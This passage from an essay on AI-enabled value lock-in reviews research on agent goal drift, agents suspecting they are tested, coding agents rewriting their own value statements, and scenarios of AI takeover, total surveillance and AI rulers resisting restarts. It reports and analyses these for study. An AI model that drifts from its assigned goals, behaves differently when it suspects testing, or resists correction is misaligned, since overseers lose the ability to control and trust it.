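This matters for how an institution briefs its restored judges, because a fresh judge shown a long series of rulings by agents that have drifted may continue the series. Unlike the flaw in Dai's example, the institution could detect this problem by briefing copies of the judge differently. Some copies could see the past rulings while others saw only the facts of the case, and a disagreement between the two groups would suggest that the past rulings were influencing the verdict. The models in the experiment also continued the record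 as their own work, whereas a judge reading someone else's rulings might be less inclined to imitate them.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to favour the sickest. In the version without a change of goal, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues ran each emergency-room experiment only five times, and each investment experiment ten times.

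Some agents' transcripts also showed that they suspected they were being tested. Menon and colleagues note that other researchers have documented this too. Such suspicion weakens any loyalty test that relies on the agent not knowing that it is being tested.

Clearing an agent's memory would not be enough to keep its goals fixed if it could also rewrite its instructions. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. The agent remembered nothing between sessions, but each session began with the code and notes saved in the previous one. A short statement of values guided its choices, with one version favouring bold changes and another favouring caution. In the main experiments, software restored the original statement before every session, and the bold and cautious agents got significantly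 different scores on four of the six tasks.

On one task, a programming contest problem, Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its values at every session. The spread in scores between agents with different starting values shrank to about a third, as the bold agents did worse and the cautious ones did better. In a preliminary analysis, most of the revised value statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

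Similar scores don't prove that the agents had come to share values. The statements also described how to work, while the goal of getting a high score stayed the same. Still, much of the effect of the founders' choice of values disappeared within 15 sessions, even though the agent started each session with no memory of the last. A reset would therefore have to restore the instructions as well as the agent, from a copy the agent could not edit. Earlier choices could still influence the agent through notes and unfinished work.

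In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (September 2026), Atif, Saha and Choudhury reported very low drift in simulated societies. They created about 1,200 AI personas with backgrounds and values taken from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Each persona debated subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age in about six conversations, carrying a summary of each one into the next. Another AI model judged which values the personas expressed.

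| Model | Expressed their assigned values at first | Drifted later | Ended up traditional and focused on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

Atif and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of personas drifted, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. They measured drift from the first two conversations, so a persona that began with the wrong values and kept them counted as stable. The later measurement covered the whole history, including those two conversations, which would have hidden some of the change. The overall mix of values moved much further from the assigned mix. Only 10.3% of the assigned profiles were both traditional and focused on economic and physical security, but the share was much higher by the end with every model.

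If an institution's founders saved an agent that had never properly taken on their values, every reset would restore the wrong ones. More information about the founders might not prevent this. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from a sample of 82 personas and left only the assigned values, the share that initially expressed those values rose to about 70% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these personas were based only on written profiles, whereas founders could spend years training and questioning an agent before they saved it.

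## Rivals, rebellion and the choice to build such an institution

Even if its AI agents stay loyal, an institution can lose power to a disaster, a revolt or a stronger rival. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could withstand all three, with few exceptions, if it has uncontested military and economic power, acts to keep that power, and can produce as many loyal AI agents as it needs.

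### Surviving disasters and revolts

With backups in many places, the institution could recover from any local disaster. For global disasters, Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural events will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The claim that the institution could last for millions of years therefore depends on an AI civilisation being hardier than ours. Asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten people by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants for several years. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and biological pandemics would not affect them.

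The institution would eventually have to leave Earth, which will become uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. Its colonies in other star systems could carry exact copies of its values and an agreed procedure for settling any differences between colonies.

Because loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, neither a mutiny nor a general strike could bring the institution down. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could watch for that. At the extreme, it could assign one AI agent to watch each person.

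Finnveden and colleagues argue that watching everyone all the time would be affordable. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output in 2022. But the price of computation has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, watching everyone would cost about $20 trillion a year after 20 years, or a fifth of 2022 output. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computing cheaper still and the world much richer.

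Watching an AI system could be harder than watching a person, because a monitor may not understand what a more capable system is doing. The institution might therefore have to keep the best AI for itself and ban anything better.

### What it would have to control

Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could probably manage with much less surveillance. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy its copies worldwide, or an army that could challenge its own. It might also have to prevent unauthorised space travel, because people beyond its reach could build a rival civilisation. That danger would disappear once it controlled all the resources within reach.

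The institution would probably not need censorship. Human regimes suppress ideas partly because they depend on supporters who might change their minds, whereas this institution would depend on loyal AI. It might still need to suppress an argument that could corrupt its agents, or block research into better AI if it relied on an older design with more stable goals.

They are most uncertain about cyberattacks. In a highly centralised world, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that would be impossible in a decentralised one. Backups may not help if they share the flaw that the hack exploits.

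Alien civilisations are the other exception, since they could be at least as powerful as the institution. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, so he says lock-in would not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues also expect us not to see another civilisation for billions of years, so aliens threaten the claim about trillions of years much more than the claim about millions. The institution could still survive contact if territory were easy enough to defend.

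### Would one power take over?

Hanson also doubts that any power will become dominant. He argues that immortal agents need not take over the world, because many of them could keep competing. He considered only one takeover scenario in MacAskill's book remotely adequate: Nick Bostrom's, in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson has long been sceptical of such scenarios.

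Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how an organisation could take over. The first project to build AGI decides whom its systems obey, and by default they obey the project's own governing board. If AI then improves fast enough, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries before they can react.

Others might stop it in time. A government could seize control of a private company's project. If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chip-making, unless it shared the AI. The outcome would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the improvement lasted and how far one project could go without outside help. Forethought's note argues only that the evidence cannot rule out a very fast and concentrated takeover. Hanson disputes that speed, and the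 disagreement remains open.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises the possibility that a world government would decay even if nobody attacked it. Large software systems and legal codes build up so many connections between their parts that they become hard to change. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would resemble.

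An AI-run institution could restore its original judges, but that would not simplify the laws and machinery that had accumulated. Decay might still take a very long time to end the institution's rule. Software owners can switch to a new program, and a younger firm can take an old one's customers, but a dominant institution has no competitor to replace it. Hanson himself notes that a government without outside competition is freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself.

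### Competition among many powers

If no power dominates, competition may keep changing the world in ways that almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Digital minds could evolve much faster, because competitors could copy and modify the ones that worked hardest.

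Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or defences so strong that each power can ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, it is at least as likely as all three failing to arise. Suppose someone gives a world government a 70% chance, coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and strong defences a 50% chance if there is no coordination either. They should then put the chance of an evolutionary future at no less than 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He also accepts that AGI might allow a civilisation to preserve its values.

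Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition or random drift remains strong, even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend. Countries might miss the chance to coordinate on AI, just as they missed the chance to put nuclear technology under international control when the 1946 Baruch Plan failed, mostly for political reasons.

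In an April 2024 comment on Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Matthew Barnett argued more broadly that cultural and evolutionary forces could change values a great deal even if people succeed in aligning AI, because civilisation has never had much central control over its values. Ryan Greenblatt replied that AGI changes this by making digital minds possible and letting groups in power be immortal. Barnett, who described his answers as quick and loose, agreed that AGI could make some forms of lock-in more likely, but doubted that any group would keep roughly the same form and power for a very long time.

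Competition changes a society's values only if some values help their holders win. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that aligned AI could remove most of this advantage, because AI systems might be equally good at gaining power whatever their ultimate goals. Two states with opposite religions could then build the same factories and weapons. But a state that spent heavily on its citizens' comfort would still have less left for weapons than one that spent nothing on it.

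Stability also uses resources, as Trammell pointed out when he asked about the storage needed for backups. In the comments on his report with colleagues, Finnveden replied by suggesting that stability might also help an institution compete. Random errors might work like cancer, splitting a civilisation into factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. He nevertheless agreed that rivalry among many powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He thinks there is a real chance that a dominant institution will exist, but the report doesn't try to show that one will.

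In his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that lock-in could happen without a world ruler. He suggests that it could come from AGI-enforced treaties, or from a single country locking in its own constitution, which could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power.

MacAskill also considers a world in which defence is much easier than attack. In the past, such periods ended when new weapons overcame castles and trenches. Once there is nothing major left to invent, a defender's advantage might last. He thinks this could happen if people settle other star systems that are easy to defend. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would probably take no more than a few hours of the Sun's total energy output, so whoever was powerful at the time might claim most of the available resources and keep them. This would settle who controls each territory,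 but the rulers would still need some way to stop their own values from drifting.

### Why anyone would build one

Almost any group that cares about the future has some reason to stop the world from straying too far from its ideals. Finnveden and colleagues mention libertarians, who might want permanent limits on interference with people's freedom, and people unsure of their values, who might want to protect the conditions for thinking about them. Many groups could also agree to ban weapons capable of destroying civilisation. Leaders might simply want to stay safe and in power during their own lifetimes. If AI makes technology and politics move much faster, they could face many upheavals in one year.

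Cost may not deter them, because an economy with AGI could be extremely rich. Trammell asked whether even a world government might accept some risk of value drift in return for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden replied that a government with modest aims could easily afford the protection, and one with unlimited aims would want it to make sure it used the vast resources in space as intended. A government that cared less about the distant future might still take the risk. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement between powerful actors a much bigger obstacle than cost, though AI systems designed to enforce a compromise might help overcome it.

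They also argue that a society will almost certainly enter a stable state eventually if it has the same chance of doing so every year. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. This calculation doesn't show which state the society would end up in, or whether anyone would have chosen it.

Founders could first make their institution stable for a few decades, then use that time to improve the technology and decide what to preserve. They would not have to commit all the resources or settle every question at the start. MacAskill calls a self-sustaining version of this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He thinks it is probably already possible to start such a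 process, because AGI may arrive within the next few years or decades.

If the periods kept doubling, 17 of them would cover more than a million years. But if the leaders had a 90% chance of surviving each period, they would have only about a 17% chance of surviving all 17. If the risk of failure instead started at 10% and halved with each period, that chance would be about 81%. Each period would therefore have to be safer than the last as well as longer.

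MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The figure is his personal judgement rather than a calculation from separate estimates. Finnveden and colleagues are more reserved, saying that perhaps almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution with a goal that its founders could not later change.

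### Tyranny, rights and safeguards

The same methods could make a tyranny permanent. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his own mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A future dictator could also design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would then not need to watch them.

Stability could also protect basic human rights, and Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. They suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Its AI guards could then prevent a coup while still letting voters change the system.

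Hanson is wary of giving any central body this much power. MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", in which a civilisation safe from catastrophe might spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible. It also proposed international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson objected that a body strong enough to enforce such plans could itself freeze values. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. His objection also applies to an institution that allows change only through approved reflection, because someone must decide what counts as reflection and could use that power to exclude unwelcome conclusions.

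Forethought's note on world government recommends several safeguards in case the first AGI project becomes a world government. A group of democratic countries would share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. The members would also have to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. This safeguard would work only if the members could still enforce the deadline when it came. In MacAskill's example, leaders who at first secure only ten years in power end up ruling permanently.

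Formation Research, a nonprofit that studies lock-in, has suggested ways to weaken the error correction that could keep a harmful AI ruler stable. People could add random noise to the AI's neural weights, make it restart regularly, or design it to wear out. They could also try to contain it or build it to accept changes to its goals. Noise would probably also make the AI worse at useful work, and Formation Research concedes that built-in restarts would fail if the system could redesign itself.

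A restart could make lock-in stronger. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe resets its agents to preserve its goal, so restarting one of them might restore the values its opponents wanted to remove. A restart would end lock-in only if someone else could take control before the system regained power. People would also have to build in these weaknesses before the AI became dominant, because afterwards it could stop them.
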